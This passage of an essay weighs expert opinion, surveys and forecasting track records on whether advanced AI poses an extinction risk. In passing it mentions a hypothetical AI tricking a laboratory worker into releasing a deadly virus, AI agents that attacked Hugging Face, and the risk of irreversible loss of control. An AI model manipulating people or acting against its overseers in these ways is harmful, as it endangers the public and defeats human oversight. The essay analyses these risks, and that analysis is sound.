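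However, engineers can know what is hard today without knowing how long it will stay hard. Yudkowsky (2017) gives two examples in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that engineers on frontier projects always find the work difficult, because nobody pays them well to do easy things, so it feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty. Tools also improve quickly. When he asked on Twitter how long after a neural network achievement one graduate could repeat it in a week, the most common answer was five years.

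The two famous mistakes Yudkowsky chose show that even the person about to succeed can be badly wrong about timing. They don't establish how often builders are wrong, since there are only two and he picked them to make his point.

The newest evidence suggests that researchers' views vary with the kind of work they do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may have known more, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join such companies, and 25 interviews aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

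Engineers whose salaries depend on AI can also be biased in either direction, because they have reasons to think it both safe and momentous. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that talk of extinction helps the dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety. But commercial interest doesn't easily explain warnings from people who leave, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future.

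Some steps in the argument lie outside a programmer's experience. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says he can easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a laboratory worker into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such a project would more likely fail. He says the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and that drug design would be very easy if they didn't. On this question, Xing's laboratory training matters more than what either man knows about neural networks.

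### What expert surveys can measure

Surveys collect the views of people who don't write essays or resign in public. The best-known ones come from Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, which has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. Some respondents estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", in the wording of the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Others estimate when machines could take over every occupation. The table gives the year in which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance.

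| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2137 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The last column should show dates no later than the column before it, but in the latest survey they are 56 years later. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that in 2016 the second group first had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and then name one that would take especially long, which may have made their final answer later. A change of wording probably wouldn't move the date by half a century if respondents had already worked out a forecast.

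The low response rate is a further problem. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received answers from about one researcher in ten. Of those who answered the questions about disaster, 51% gave it a chance of at least 10%. Depending on the views of those who didn't answer, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 4% to about 96%. Neither extreme is likely, since most groups of researchers had answered at similar rates in 2023, but similar rates don't rule out the possibility that some people ignored the survey because they found the subject silly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential are overrepresented. AI Impacts suspects that the survey has too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used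 to.

An open letter is harder still to interpret because it includes only the names of people who agree with it. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed one in July 2026, but calculating a percentage would require knowing how many of their colleagues declined.

Similar estimates of the danger can also refer to very different events. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives a 10% figure from the MIT AI Risk Initiative for something much broader. The earliest estimate below comes from a survey that Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025).

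| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No limit | 10% (median) |
| MIT's panel of over 270 experts | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | Five years | 10% |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | A "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome | No limit | About a third |

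A single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so the MIT figure is almost no evidence about extinction. Portfolio also mentions a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with AI Impacts' result, because a person can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about other things.

Quick polls deserve even less weight. Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about self-improving AI, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought it already existed. But about 6% thought superintelligence already existed, which suggests that some respondents were using the terms loosely.

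### Track records

Both sides have made bad forecasts, so their records don't clearly show whom to trust. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence by 2023, though he wouldn't have been surprised to see it arrive as late as 2030, which has not yet passed. Early descriptions of takeoff, in which a small project's program rewrites itself over a few days, don't match what happened either. Several companies spent enormous sums over several years, and their models could discuss ethics sensibly long before they could help much with research.

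Sceptics have done no better at predicting what machines could do. Robin Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least another century. In 2023 Steven Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander quotes him as doubting that AI would "improve exponentially". These two forecasts were clearly too low, but they aren't a fair sample of sceptical forecasts, because Alexander was collecting an opponent's mistakes.

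El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that sixty years had produced no case of sustained self-improvement, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. As evidence of diminishing returns, he compared rising research spending with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so a model that halves its errors each time, going from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5%, gains 25 points and then only 12.5. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably because of AI. People still direct that research, so El Louadi's claim about sustained self-improvement still stands, but his claim about acceleration looks much weaker.

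Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable if they are to differ from religious arguments. It's reasonable to ask this of people who predict extinction, and equally of people who say that AGI is decades away. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was decades away, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not put away the contents of a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that programs would not reach 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which they were then scoring 50% to 60%. Within months a program had reached about 70%, which was closer to the threshold but had not disproved the forecast by the time Yudkowsky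 wrote about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to make such comparisons fair by collecting numerical forecasts from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, then checking their accuracy later, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In spring 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist by 2100 and, if it did, an even chance that it would exist by 2050. Together these imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is the best evidence so far that experts as a group have been too cautious about capability. It doesn't show who is right about extinction, because nobody can score those forecasts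 in the same way.

### Waiting for an alarm

Many engineers accept that AI might become dangerous but think it is too early to do anything about it. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, compared this concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2015 Littman likened safety work to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who collect many such remarks, reply that safety may take longer to develop than the AI itself. If safety takes 15 years to develop, and superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 40, people who start now have a 38% chance of being too late. Waiting ten years raises that chance to 63%.

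The calculation assumes that early work is useful, which Littman denied. His objection was stronger in 2015 than it is now, because researchers can now test safety methods on systems that companies already sell. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort each objection in their survey by the mistake they think the sceptic has made, so the survey is useful for finding objections but unreliable for judging them. When sceptics point out that catastrophe requires many things to go wrong together, for instance, the two answer that AI is already harmful, which doesn't address how likely a catastrophe is.

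Anyone who prefers to wait before acting needs a sign that tells them when to act. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people obey it because everyone hears it and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI, because experts would be able to dispute every sign of it.

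Experts have disputed most of the proposed warning signs. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was close. Machines have passed all these milestones without producing agreement that it is. Experts also disagree about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were an early case of what Bostrom feared or the product of a badly run test.

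One of Yudkowsky's readers compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 comes up. But AI researchers have had more warning than that, because their predicted date for machines that can do every task moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had argued for a slow takeoff, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

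Another reader suggested picking a milestone in advance and training people to react to it, as schools do with fire drills. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is much like such a milestone, though the company announced no immediate action on crossing it.

### Small chances of vast harm

Cegłowski complained that alarmists multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. Philosophers associate this kind of reasoning with Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of eternal bliss is reason enough to believe in God. Suppose a septillion people (10²⁴) might live in the future. An action with one chance in a sextillion (10²¹) of saving them all would save a thousand lives on average, and people could use such calculations to justify almost anything. Nobody can estimate such chances, and the same action might have an equally tiny chance of making things worse.

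*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, replies that people who work on AI safety don't reason like this. When asked for the chance of human extinction within ten years, they gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. The author's own guess is about 1%. With 8.3 billion people alive, even that amounts to 83 million deaths on average, without counting anyone not yet born. Bostrom's 2026 calculations also leave out future people.

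This answers the charge as Cegłowski put it, but it relies on probabilities that come from opinion. Someone who thinks nobody can tell a 10% risk from a 0.001% one will not be persuaded by the figure of 83 million.

A reader who works in AI safety offered a better version of the objection, which is that one person's influence on the risk may be tiny even if the risk is large. Suppose 10,000 researchers together reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each reduces it by one in a million, which is equivalent to saving about 8,300 lives. That probability is small, but far larger than one in a sextillion. Littman's problem is harder to answer, because the calculation is worthless if the researchers can't tell whether their work reduces the risk at all.

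How much precaution a 1% or 10% risk would justify also depends on what we would have to give up. Testing a model before its release is a small sacrifice compared with stopping development for decades, especially if Bostrom is right about the lives that would be lost through delay. Worrying about superintelligence can also draw attention away from other problems. Cegłowski feared that it would lead people to neglect surveillance and carelessly built automatic systems, and El Louadi says much the same about lost jobs and the concentration of power. Some measures would help with both kinds of problem, such as letting outsiders inspect the leading companies. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 72% of researchers wanted more work on AI safety. Slowing development would be a bigger sacrifice, and they were evenly split on pace, with 34% preferring faster development over the next five years and 34%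 slower.
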